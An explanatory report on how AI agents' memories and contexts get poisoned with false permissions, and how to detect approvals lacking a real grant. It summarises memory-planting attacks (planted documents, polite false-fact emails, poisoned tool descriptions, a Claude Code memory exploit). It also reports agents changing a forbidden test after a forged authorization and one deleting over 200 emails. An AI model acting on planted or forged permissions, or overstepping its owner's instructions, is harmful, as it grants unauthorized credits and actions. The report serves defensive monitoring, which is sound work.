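# Detecting Context Poisoning in AI Agents from Anomalous Approvals and Policy Exceptions

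## What context poisoning is and how an old record changes a later decision

Context poisoning occurs when false or malicious content enters the text an AI agent works from and changes the agent's later decisions. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks with some independence, such as reading mail, looking up accounts, running other software and sometimes deciding on requests. Many of these decisions depend on a history of earlier messages and notes the agent has kept. If that history contains a permission nobody gave, the agent may approve a request it should have refused. The approval will look correct because it is consistent with the text the agent worked from.

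"Context" here means all the text a model receives when it makes a decision. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. *How Chat Memory Manipulation Can Ruin Your AI System*, an article from the Dutch Java developers' association NLJUG, explains that developers create the appearance of memory by including the earlier messages of a conversation in each new request. An agent's context usually also includes the operator's instructions, summaries of older exchanges, stored memories, documents and tool results, all in the same stretch of text. Labels can mark who supplied each part, but they are also just text, and the model may ignore them.

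In this example, a company's agent decides on account credits, which reduce a customer's bill after a fault or complaint. The agent handles 2,000 requests a week, 20 from each of 100 customers. Under the written rule, a manager must sign off on any credit above a set limit. Some credits above the limit normally go through without sign-off for legitimate reasons, such as a standing arrangement with a large customer. Each of these is a policy exception, an approval of a request that the agent would have refused or sent to someone else if it had followed the written rule. Exceptions make up 2% of requests, or 40 a week, an average of one per customer every two and a half weeks.

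The agent's memory contains a note that a customer's requests "are already approved", but no manager approved them. The note is a false grant, a permission in the agent's context that no authorized person gave. The term also covers a permission that a manager once gave but that has since expired, been withdrawn, or become broader than the manager intended.

### Four stages in the life of a record

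The note can affect a credit only if somebody or something writes it, the store keeps it, retrieval returns it, and the agent uses it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways that agents write to memory. In the first, the model that deals with the customer also has a memory tool, and calls it when something seems worth keeping. In the second, a separate memory manager watches the exchange and decides what to save. That manager often runs after the conversation has ended, and when it does, a defence cannot step in during the conversation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes agents that save a summary, a few extracted facts, a sequence of steps that worked, or the whole message word for word.

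The record may lie untouched in storage for weeks, but some stores delete older entries in favour of newer ones, and some merge details from a new entry into an old one. Merging could put the note about the customer inside an entry that began as a manager's genuine remark. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering" and considers it very hard to trace.

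Retrieval selects stored records and puts them in the context. A common method converts each record, and the new request, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system can compute how close each record is to the request and retrieve the closest few. Other systems use a second model to pick the relevant records, or place every record in the context each time. With either selective method, the note about the customer stays out of the context until a request resembles it.

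Use comes last. The model reads the request together with the retrieved note and produces a decision. Pulipaka and colleagues put the whole path into two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here U is the input when the write happens, M is the store before the write, and M′ is the store after it. W is the writing mechanism, R is retrieval, G is the model's generation of an answer, and U′ is the later input. The decision y depends on U′ and on what R retrieves, and U no longer appears in the second line. An investigator who opens the session in which the agent approved the credit will therefore find the customer's request and the note, but not the e-mail the note came from, unless the system recorded the note's origin.

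### Poisoned threads, poisoned memory and prompt injection

Prompt injection is better known than memory poisoning. In a prompt injection, the model obeys an outsider's text, often hidden in a web page or an email, as though it came from the user. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT firm Conscia, told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas an assistant may recall a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

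Context poisoning and prompt injection overlap, since injection is a common way to get a record written. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, treats persistence as the mark of poisoning in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines technique AML.T0080 as manipulating the context of an agent's model to change the agent's behaviour persistently. The technique has two sub-techniques. MITRE's *Memory* describes AML.T0080.000, in which the adversary alters the store that carries information from one chat session to the next. The adversary can do this through direct or indirect prompt injection.

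MITRE's *Thread* describes the other sub-technique, AML.T0080.001, in which an adversary introduces instructions into a chat thread rather than the memory store. The instructions affect the agent's behaviour for the rest of that thread, which may continue over several sessions and be shared by several people. MITRE's example is an agent in a Slack channel, where one participant's message can influence how the agent later deals with the others. If the credit agent ran one long thread for each customer, a false approval in a thread would remain there until somebody closed it, but closing the thread would not remove a note from long-term memory.

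The second widely used list comes from OWASP, a community of security practitioners known for ranking software risks. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, drawing on more than 100 contributors. Its entry ASI06 is titled Memory & Context Poisoning. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, paraphrases the entry to include the document collections an agent searches as well as its memory and current context. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead instead emphasizes that the agent carries untrusted input forward and keeps treating it as trusted.

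MITRE's definitions refer to an adversary, but the credit agent could acquire its note without one. Suppose a manager approves a single credit for the customer and the agent saves this as a general approval. The agent has poisoned its own memory, and the next credit above the limit will go through just as it would after an attack. Habler similarly warns companies not to mistake permanence for accuracy, since a persistent instruction may be a manipulation or just an outdated rule. Agents can also make errors when they turn messages into memories. In experiments by Torres and colleagues, two of the four models did this less accurately than the others. Those errors hindered the attacker, but such errors can also occur with legitimate messages, and a summary can change the scope of a permission in the same way.

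The wider sense of poisoning is more useful for monitoring approvals, because an exception looks the same whether a fraudster or a careless summary produced it. Reviewers can establish intent afterwards.

### How often each stage succeeds in tests

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately. Their attacker controls a document that the user hands to the assistant, and sees neither the memory store nor the later conversation. An automated search, in which one model proposed wordings and another criticised the failures, produced a reusable template for planting any chosen memory. For attacks on what an agent does, as opposed to what it says, they tried 200 combinations of document and goal. They then placed planted memories among harmless ones and started new sessions in a simulated agent environment, half of them with tasks related to the planted memory and half with tasks on unrelated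 subjects. A separate model did the retrieving. The figures for agent tasks are percentages:

| Model | Written, memory tool | Written, external manager | Retrieved, related task | Retrieved, distant task | Used once retrieved, related task | Used once retrieved, distant task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 61.5 | 98 | 13 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 96 | 13 | 79 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 94 | 14 | 60 | 6 |
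| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 | 59 | 95 | 13 | 89 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81 | 65 | 95 | 18 | 82 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 82.5 | 95 | 15 | 80 | 11 |

The models differ most in how often they store planted memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of them and often refused outright, while GPT-5.4 stored 97%. Some of this difference depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The models differ less once a memory is stored. Agents retrieved stored records 94% to 98% of the time for related tasks, against 13% to 18% for distant ones. After retrieving a record for a related task, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases, with Claude at 60%. A model that is good at refusing to store suspicious material therefore gives much less protection against a record that is already stored.

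The attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so the rates multiply. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the full attack succeeds in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of distant ones. Claude's rates with an external manager multiply to about 3%, which suggests that the bottom of the range reflects Claude's refusals at the start.

If the retrieval figures hold for the credit agent, it would retrieve the note almost every time that customer asks for a credit and seldom during other tasks. An auditor who samples the agent's other work would probably see nothing wrong. It is less clear whether the agent would also retrieve the note when a different customer asks for a credit, because the distant tasks in the study were on entirely different subjects and this request would be on the same one.

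Torres and colleagues tested an attack they call GhostWriter on personal assistants that handle office e-mail and calendars. They ran five published memory designs with each of four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4-mini and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 2.5) and let every agent build up a memory from a simulated working week. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. In one, an e-mail claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the agents wrote 98% of the planted records into memory. An attack counted as activated if a harmless request later brought back the record and the agent's behaviour shifted as the attacker wished. Activation averaged about 60%. The lowest rate was 28%, for Llama with ExpeL, a design that treats memories as examples of past attempts and not as established facts.

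The writing rates in the two studies probably differ because most of the GhostWriter agents keep nearly everything that arrives. In the sleeper-memory study, the planted text was stored only if the model or the memory manager selected it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly reports that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit.

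These rates may not carry over to a working company. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an earlier attack, MINJA, with reported success above 95% for writing to memory and above 70% overall. A January 2026 paper objected that those numbers came from idealised conditions. The same caution applies to GhostWriter, whose office, mail and test tasks were all synthetic. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the public web versions of three assistants and planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. However, they drew these attempts from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. The result shows that deployed products can store a planted memory, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

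### Why the delay defeats a single check

Inspecting each record only when the agent writes it can miss harmful records, partly because they need not contain anything that looks like an attack. Torres and colleagues wrote each of their planted messages in two versions, a commanding one and a polite one that only stated false facts or made requests. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the commanding messages and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter, a filter trained for this purpose, caught none of either kind. The note in the credit example is like the polite messages, since it contains no command, only the statement that some requests "are already approved".

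That sentence could also be true, depending on what a manager did, but reading the note alone can't confirm it. A permission that was genuine when the agent saved it may also lapse a month later, even though a check at the time of saving would have correctly passed it.

Checking records before they are written to memory still helps. In the check Torres and colleagues built, one model scores each candidate record on seven points, including its source and potential for harm, and a second model looks for signs that the record has manipulated the first. This cut the share of planted records that entered memory to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but 77% still got through on Llama. When the researchers added a second screen at retrieval, attack success fell to under 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. They tested only attackers who knew nothing of the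 defence, so the results would probably be worse against attackers who did. Some planted records still remain, and one is enough to affect every later request it matches.

Reviewing one session at a time also fails, because each session can look normal on its own. The agent approves nothing improper in the session where it writes the note. In the session where it approves the credit, it receives only an ordinary request and one of its own memories.

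*AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, in Homeland Security Newswire, describes the same problem with an example close to the credit one, in which somebody slips a line into an employee's notebook saying that one person's requests already have approval. The researcher who wrote it worked with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary to examine 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. Some attacks stayed hard to tell from normal behaviour through much of an interaction, and those that waited for a trigger or shifted the agent's behaviour slowly could escape evaluations that looked only at individual steps. The stored record connects the original tampering to the later decision, so a monitor has to follow decisions over weeks and be able to trace each one back to the record behind it.

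### Use outside the laboratory

The best count of real attempts concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed AI-related links in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that aimed to plant something in an assistant's memory. The companies usually put the prompt behind a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself. Ready-made website plugins can create these buttons, which helps to explain why companies in such different industries used the same trick.

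Microsoft counted attempts but did not establish how many of them left a memory behind, and it notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time as protections changed. These companies also wanted recommendations, and a preference for one supplier differs from permission to skip a manager's sign-off, even if both enter the memory store the same way.

Cisco's researchers found a way to poison the memory of a real product, the coding agent Claude Code, and named it MemoryTrap; it was a research finding, not an attack on a customer. When a developer using the agent copied a software project and agreed to install the packages it needed, the attacker's content entered the agent's persistent memory and global settings. It could then shape the agent's behaviour in other projects and after a restart. OWASP reports that after Cisco's disclosure Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code,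 stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent highly trusts. That change, in version 2.1.50, narrowed the path Cisco had found.

Microsoft found no hackers or scammers behind the prompts in its sample. In November 2026, O'Flaherty still presented memory poisoning as a technique researchers were warning about. So far, false permissions appear mainly in lists of what could happen. For example, the security company Forcepoint names fake approval chains and security rules among the things an attacker might plant, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*

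Microsoft's sample contained no false permissions, but that is only moderately reassuring. Microsoft found its cases by searching links in e-mail, where the planting leaves a visible trace. A false approval that surfaces weeks later in a company's own records would leave no such trace in e-mail. An agent's own error about what a manager agreed to would not appear in any count of attacks.

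## How a permission nobody gave gets into an agent's history

An outsider can plant a false grant in an agent's history, but one can also get there in four ways that need no outsider. The agent's memory process can build it out of ordinary messages. A summary can keep a claim of approval but omit the warning that nobody had checked it. The agent's software can reuse a genuine approval after the circumstances have changed. Or the rule that made approval necessary can drop out of a crowded context, so the agent doesn't see that it needs permission. Any of these five could lead the credit agent to approve the same above-limit credit, but how the approval looks in the company's records would depend on which one happened.

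### An outsider plants the permission

The planted text may be a short note, like the one in the credit agent's memory, or a document laid out like a company policy, which the agent finds when it looks up the rule on credits. The experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Torres and colleagues showed that agents often store and use planted text. A false permission faces one more obstacle than a false fact, because it usually contradicts a rule the agent can also see.

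In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, deal with that conflict. Zhang gave them seven software repair tasks. Each contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions prohibited changing the test. In one set of runs, the models also received a false claim that someone in charge had authorized the change, in a message with lower priority than the instructions. A model that acted on the claim broke the rule.

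The models changed the test in 3 of the 52 usable runs with the forged permission, and in none of the runs without it. Claude never changed it in 20 runs, reasoning that a message from that source could not override a standing rule. Gemini changed it in 1 of 14 runs and restored it on the next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol changed it in 2 of 18 runs, and seems to have been influenced by how easy editing was. When Sol had to write out every change as a formal patch, it seriously considered editing the test in 1 of 7 runs and never edited it. With a full set of editing tools, it considered the edit in 5 of 7 runs and made it in 2.

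These samples are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that a recent model will usually reject a forged permission if it can see the rule and can also see that the permission came in somebody's message. With a planted memory, the agent can't see that the permission came in a message, because the text has become one of the agent's own notes by the time the agent reads it.

A planted note would probably show up in the approvals as a run of exceptions favouring one customer. The agent would approve nearly all of that customer's above-limit credits, for similar reasons and based on the same record, but the managers' own log would contain no matching approval. If the system kept the record's origin, a reviewer could trace it to an outside e-mail, web page or document. A planted policy document would be harder to spot this way because it could loosen the rule for every customer.

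### The agent's memory builds a permission from ordinary messages

An agent that keeps a memory has to rewrite it as new messages arrive, and some of those messages grant, narrow or withdraw permissions. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) measured how often this routine rewriting produces a permission that nobody gave. "Endogenous" means that the error arises inside the agent's own records, with no attacker involved. "Laundering" means that the rewriting turns a message that carried no authority into a permission.

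The benchmark EAL-Bench divides the work between two models. The writer reads a company's messages in blocks and maintains a memory of who may do what. The executor later receives a request and the memory, but not the original messages, and decides whether to act. A hidden program called the ledger replays the genuine grants, changes and revocations to determine what the company actually authorized. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount or the category, so that only one request in each pair is authorized.

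In one case, an approver lets a buyer purchase lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to USD 6,000, and later narrows the permission to lunches. After that, a record in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record only describes the supplier, but the writer copies the category into the stored permission. When a USD 6,000 order for reception refreshments arrives, the stored permission covers it and the executor places the order.

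Cerruti and colleagues define the error for a single request like this:

F(M, a) = 1 if A(S, a) = 0 and A_M(M, a) = 1; otherwise F(M, a) = 0

Here a is the requested action, S is the true state of permissions according to the ledger, and M is the stored memory. A equals 1 if the true state authorizes the action, and A_M equals 1 if the memory does. The false-authority rate is the share of unauthorized requests for which the memory contains a permission anyway:

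False-authority rate = P(F = 1 | A(S, a) = 0)

The rate describes the memory before the executor acts. It can only be computed for structured records, with separate fields for the buyer, supplier, category, limit and dates, because a program cannot reliably check free text. For free text, Cerruti and colleagues counted the executor's subsequent actions instead.

They ran seven models as writers and two as executors, on tasks from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. The table gives the percentage of unauthorized requests that the executors carried out:

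| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written in one pass over the full history | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Free text, updated block by block | 16.5 | 6.1 | 22.0 |
| Structured, written in one pass | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Structured, updated block by block | 26.6 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| Structured, rebuilt from the full history every three blocks | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

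Memory writers made few mistakes when they saw the whole history at once, but many more when they updated an existing memory, because they never saw the earlier messages again and carried each mistake forward. Most deployed memories have to be updated this way because a company's history keeps growing. Rebuilding the memory from the full history helped, but the benefit could disappear quickly. In one procurement test, executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

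For the structured memories that writers updated block by block, the false-authority rates were 25.9% in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance, almost the same as the rates of unauthorized action. This suggests that the executors followed the permissions recorded in memory, and Cerruti and colleagues confirmed it by taking memories that contained a false permission and rerunning the same requests with the correct record in its place. The executors took the unauthorized action in 386 of 390 trials (99.0%) with the false permission and in 1 of 390 with the correct record. The models in Zhang's tests had mostly refused a forged permission that arrived as a message, but these executors were different models, and the memory was their only evidence of what the company allowed, so they had little reason to doubt it.

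#### What repetition does

The main cases differed in many ways at once, so Cerruti and colleagues generated 108 more procurement histories to isolate one cause. In each history, an approver grants a permission and later changes it. Then zero, two or four messages repeat the old terms. These restatements come from colleagues or automated status lines, never from the approver. The histories form groups of three that differ only in the restatements, with the same dates, requests and other messages. Each writer processed every history once, which gave 756 unauthorized requests for each number of restatements.

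The memory wrongly authorized 4 of the 756 requests (0.5%) with no restatements, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four. The rise from zero to two is far too large to be chance, but the fall from two to four may well be, since the 95% intervals overlap (14.9% to 20.3% and 11.1% to 16.0%) and each writer ran only once. A few restatements can therefore revive an old permission, but these results don't show that more restatements make the problem worse.

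The form of the change may matter too. The false-authority rate was 18.5% when the approver amended the existing permission and 6.4% when the approver revoked it and issued a new one. The two sets of histories also differed in dates, limits and surrounding text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The credit agent could easily meet the same conditions. A manager might lower the limit for a customer's standing arrangement while the billing system still shows the old figure and a colleague quotes it in an e-mail. The agent's memory may then revert to the old limit, even though neither message is a lie or an attack.

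#### Old permissions and the agent's own log

Cerruti and colleagues traced each failure to the update where it began, and used three models to label the writer's mistake. In 815 of 819 procurement failures and 442 of 464 finance failures, the writer had applied a restatement as though it were a change of permission. In 503 of 529 cybersecurity failures, the memory system had rejected the writer's update, typically because it was malformed or too long. The rejected update contained a genuine revocation or replacement, so the old permission stayed active. An observer would find no false message in that history.

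The agent's own records can also turn into permissions. In a separate test, Cerruti and colleagues added a log line to the history after each request and let the writer update the memory from it. Over three passes through the requests, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 in a control where the added lines had no content. In one case, the executor correctly escalated an unauthorized USD 5,700 order for a coffee service. The writer read the log line about the escalation and created an active permission for that buyer, supplier, category and amount. If the credit agent's memory worked this way, sending a request to a manager could create the permission before the manager answered.

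The log had a modest overall effect on unauthorized actions, raising their rate to 2.7 percentage points above the control after the third pass. The effect on legitimate work was much larger, with agents carrying out authorized requests 14.3 points less often than the control. A company could therefore first notice this fault as a rise in wrong refusals.

#### Why a genuine source is not enough

As one defence, Cerruti and colleagues tried a filter that deletes a permission record if any source it cites comes from somebody who cannot grant permission. The filter cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid records cited a colleague as well as the approver. After filtering, 5.4% of unauthorized requests still had a permission in memory. Those records cited a real approver but misstated the approver's decision, for instance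 by omitting a revocation.

A simpler defence was to instruct the writer to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted. In the generated histories, this lowered the false-authority rate to 4.1% with either two or four restatements. But in the cybersecurity tasks, the same instruction led writers to produce more updates that the memory system rejected, and unauthorized actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%.

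These rates depend on the test. The companies and tools were synthetic, and Cerruti and colleagues refined the cases to include difficult ones. None of the seven writers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results show what triggers the failure and that it happens without an attacker, but a company should not expect a quarter of its own agent's unauthorized purchases to go through.

An approval produced this way will usually resemble a real permission. The buyer and supplier will be right, and the amount may be one that the approver once allowed. The record behind it may link to the approver's original message. The errors need not benefit anyone outside the company, and they will tend to appear after permissions change. A reviewer who checks only whether a permission exists will find one, so the reviewer has to compare each detail of the approval with the latest version of that permission.

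### A summary drops the word "unverified"

Sometimes a claim of permission loses its attached warning as it passes through a system. Suppose a customer writes that an account manager has approved a credit, and the agent that reads the message notes "approved according to the customer, not verified". If another component shortens this to "credit approved", the omission alone creates a false record of permission.

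*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, July 2026) audited how often ordinary components obscure the fact that a claimed authorization is unverified. Hu passed notes containing such a claim through summarisers and through memory compressors, which are models that shorten a note for storage. None of these components was instructed to deceive. Two strong models graded 60 summaries and 250 memory notes without knowing which component had produced them. They recorded whether each output kept the claim's unverified status, weakened it, lost it, or left out the claim altogether.

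The summarisers lost the status in 10% to 13% of their outputs. The memory compressors lost it in anywhere from 36% (Mistral-7B) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8B), and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than even the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. All five compressors were open-weight models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. But small models are a plausible choice for this job, because an agent has to compress its memory constantly and at low cost.

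Hu also found that searching for the word "unverified" gives a misleading count of the notes that preserved the doubt. The compressors removed the label in 60% to 100% of notes, but some of those notes expressed the same doubt in other words. In other cases, the words survived but no longer clearly applied to the claim. Replacing one summariser with a better one raised the survival rate of the status wording from 59% to 98%, but some of the better summaries stated the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end.

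Models that review requests, if they had heeded the warning at all, approved risky requests much more often once it was gone.

The resulting approval looks well founded because the note the agent read supports its stated reason, that somebody authorized the credit. A second reviewer who reads the same note will probably agree. The fault is visible only if the system has kept the earlier version, which still contained the warning. Because the compressor treats everyone's messages alike, the exceptions would go to any customer who claims to have approval. They might begin when the company changes the model that writes its summaries.

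### The software reuses a real approval in new circumstances

The agent or its software can also apply a genuine permission to something the approver never considered. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer. They ask the user before running certain commands, and many let the user approve a command permanently to avoid being asked again.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined the source code of eight such agents to find out what they save when a user approves. Four of the agents save a rule that can approve later actions. The saved rule contains much less than the user saw:

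| Agent | What the saved rule keeps | What a later match ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | Everything else about the action |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the program | The rest of the command |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Any later words, and the original task, project and reason |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | The task for which the user approved it |

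For example, a user of Gemini CLI might approve a command that changes the access settings of one file, note.txt. The software saves a rule that contains only the name of the program, chmod, so the rule also matches later chmod commands on other files. Codex saves more of the command, but its rule also applies in later sessions and other projects.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly these rules accumulate. They took actions that would normally need the user's approval and calculated the share that no longer did after the agent had completed h harmless tasks:

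CHE(h) = Pr[M(G_h, a) = allow | M(G_0, a) ≠ allow]

CHE is conditional history exposure, G_h is the set of rules saved after h tasks, G_0 is the initial empty set, and M is the software's decision on action a. After one task, CHE was 100% for Goose and 12% for Gemini CLI. After 64 tasks, it had risen to 84% for Gemini CLI but reached only 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode. More precise rules therefore greatly limit the problem.

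A saved approval can permit something the user never approved, because the same command can have a different effect later. Zhang and colleagues ran Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases in which the command stayed the same but something it relied on had changed, such as the program that a name referred to or the contents of a script. Attacks succeeded 24.9 percentage points more often on average with saved approvals than without them. In a separate simulation with 508 attack cases, some attacks succeeded even when a rule matched only the exact file, account or recipient that the user had approved. Restricting every approval to its original task stopped them all, but meant asking the user again each time.

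These saved rules are in the agent's software, not in the context, so the model does not read them. The simulation supports this, since models did not generally attempt more harmful actions as the rules accumulated, but the software let more of their attempts through. A stored note can cause the same failure inside the context, as when the credit agent saves a manager's approval of a single credit as a general approval.

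A credit that goes through on a reused approval may not look like an approval to an observer, because nobody makes a new decision and no request reaches a manager. A search of the records will find a real person who gave a real permission, but they gave it while looking at a different case.

### The rule falls out of a crowded context

The credit agent looks for permission only because a rule requires a manager to approve large credits. If that rule is missing from its context, the agent can approve a large credit without any false permission.

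A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the material exceeds that limit, a component called a context manager cuts or summarises part of it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied whether rules survive this process. A rule can vanish, or a summary can weaken it, for example by turning "delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" into "clean up artifacts when appropriate". A rule can also remain word for word but become attached to the wrong file or customer.

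Santos-Grueiro took recorded histories from two frameworks for building agents, AutoGen and OpenHands, and simulated what would happen as the context filled up. The measure of crowding is

ρ = T / B

where T is the amount of ordinary material competing for space and B is the space available for it. At ρ = 1 the material just fits. The simulation placed a rule either in a protected part of the context or among the ordinary messages near the start of the task. The table shows how often the rule reached the model intact, in per cent:

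| Context manager | Place of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, limit on total length | Protected | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AutoGen, limit on total length | Ordinary messages | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | Ordinary messages | 43 | 15 | 0 |
| AutoGen, keeps recent messages | Ordinary messages | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| OpenHands, drops old messages | Protected | 100 | 100 | 100 |
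| OpenHands, drops old messages | Ordinary messages | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenHands, summarises old messages | Ordinary messages | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a rule survived depended almost entirely on where it was placed. If a manager types a new limit into a long conversation with the credit agent, the limit becomes an ordinary message, and the context manager may drop it along with other old messages. It would survive if it were in the protected part of the context.

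The study shows that a rule can disappear before a decision, but not how often its disappearance causes a wrong approval. The recorded histories were far from filling the context (the highest ρ was 0.113), so Santos-Grueiro had to create the crowding artificially. In the main behavioural test, Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials with five models and removed or damaged the rule in all 20 trials designed to do so, yet no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90. The tool descriptions still contained hints of the rule, which may have helped.

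At least one reported case involved real harm. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 news report about an e-mail agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when its software compressed the context, and it deleted more than 200 messages the owner had only asked it to review.

A credit approved for this reason would leave the least evidence. The agent would not know of a rule requiring permission, so it would neither cite a permission nor mark the credit as an exception. A monitor that counts only the exceptions the agent reports would miss the credit, but a separate program that checks every credit against the written rule would catch it. Finding the cause would also require a record of the text the model had received. The errors would probably appear in long threads, for any customer, and might stop when somebody started a new thread.

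### What an approval without a grant proves

Only the planted permission requires an attacker. Misread messages, lost warnings, saved approvals and missing rules all occur in ordinary operation, and the studies of memory updates and summaries produced them without hostile input. Attackers can still exploit each of these weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used harmless tasks to collect the approvals that a later attack would need, and an outsider could crowd an agent's context by sending very long documents. So an approval that traces back to an ordinary weakness may still be part of an attack.

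A model can also approve a request wrongly by misreading a correct history. When Cerruti and colleagues gave executors the complete messages in place of a memory, the executors carried out none of 72 unauthorized requests in procurement, 25 of 192 in finance, and 43 of 128 in cybersecurity. Once a reviewer has ruled out that kind of misreading, an approval without a valid grant proves that there is a fault in the agent's history or in the rules saved alongside it, but not that anybody attacked the agent.

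## Recording approvals and checking each one against a real grant

To find approvals that lack a valid grant, a company needs a detailed record of each approval and a separate list of the permissions its managers gave. The agent's account cannot replace that list, because an agent that has read a false grant will report it as real.

### What to record for each approval

The software around the agent should save a record every time the agent lets a request go ahead, even if the agent didn't treat the request as an exception, since the rule may have dropped out of its context. For the credit agent, a record could look like this:

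| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and exact arguments | Credit of $750 to customer E's account, 14 September, 10:02 |
| Requester | The customer's purchasing contact, by email |
| Rule applied | Credit policy, version 7: a manager signs off on credits above $500 |
| Grant relied on | The grant's number, or the text the agent treated as a grant |
| Issuer, scope and expiry | As they stood in the agent's context |
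| Everything in the context | Each memory, summary and document, with its text, writer and date |

Approval records can easily omit the exact arguments of an action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard on agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. If a log contains only "credit approved", a reviewer cannot tell whether the credit was $75 or $7,500. The software should copy the arguments from the instruction that reaches the billing system, because the agent's explanation may misstate them.

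The context row takes the most work. The record needs the memory's exact text, or a link to a saved copy together with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does), because the store may later merge or delete the entry that a memory's number refers to. The record should also identify the message or document the agent was reading when it wrote the memory. Agents write most of their own memories, so "written by the credit agent" would be true of the planted note but wouldn't help an investigator trace its source.

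Tool descriptions, which tell the agent how to use each tool, also belong in the record because they are part of the model's input. Microsoft describes an illustrative case in which a finance team's agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. The service's developer adds a hidden instruction to the tool's description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices. The agent complies, and each of its actions stays within its normal permissions. An investigator could find the cause only in a saved copy of the description.

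### Logging what the surrounding software retrieves

A stored record can reach the model in two ways. The agent may call a search tool, in which case the call appears in the log of its tool use. Or the harness, the software that runs the agent, may search the memory store before it calls the model and paste the results into the prompt. The agent then makes no tool call, so a log of the credit agent's tool calls would show that it looked up the account and issued the credit, but not that it read the note in between. The harness therefore has to log its own retrievals, including the query, the records it found, and the records it placed in the context.

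OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides a common format for part of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their own activity, and a span is the record of a single operation. The conventions define separate spans for calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool, so a retrieval by the harness can have its own entry. But most of the content an approval record needs is optional or missing:

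| Information | Available in the conventions? | Included by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and model | Yes | Yes, if available |
| Name of the tool | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments and results of the tool call | Yes | No |
| Instructions and messages the model received | Yes | No |
| Search query | Yes | No |
| Retrieved documents | Yes, with at least an identifier and a relevance score | No |
| Writer and date of each document | No | – |
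| Rule, grant, issuer, scope and expiry | No | – |

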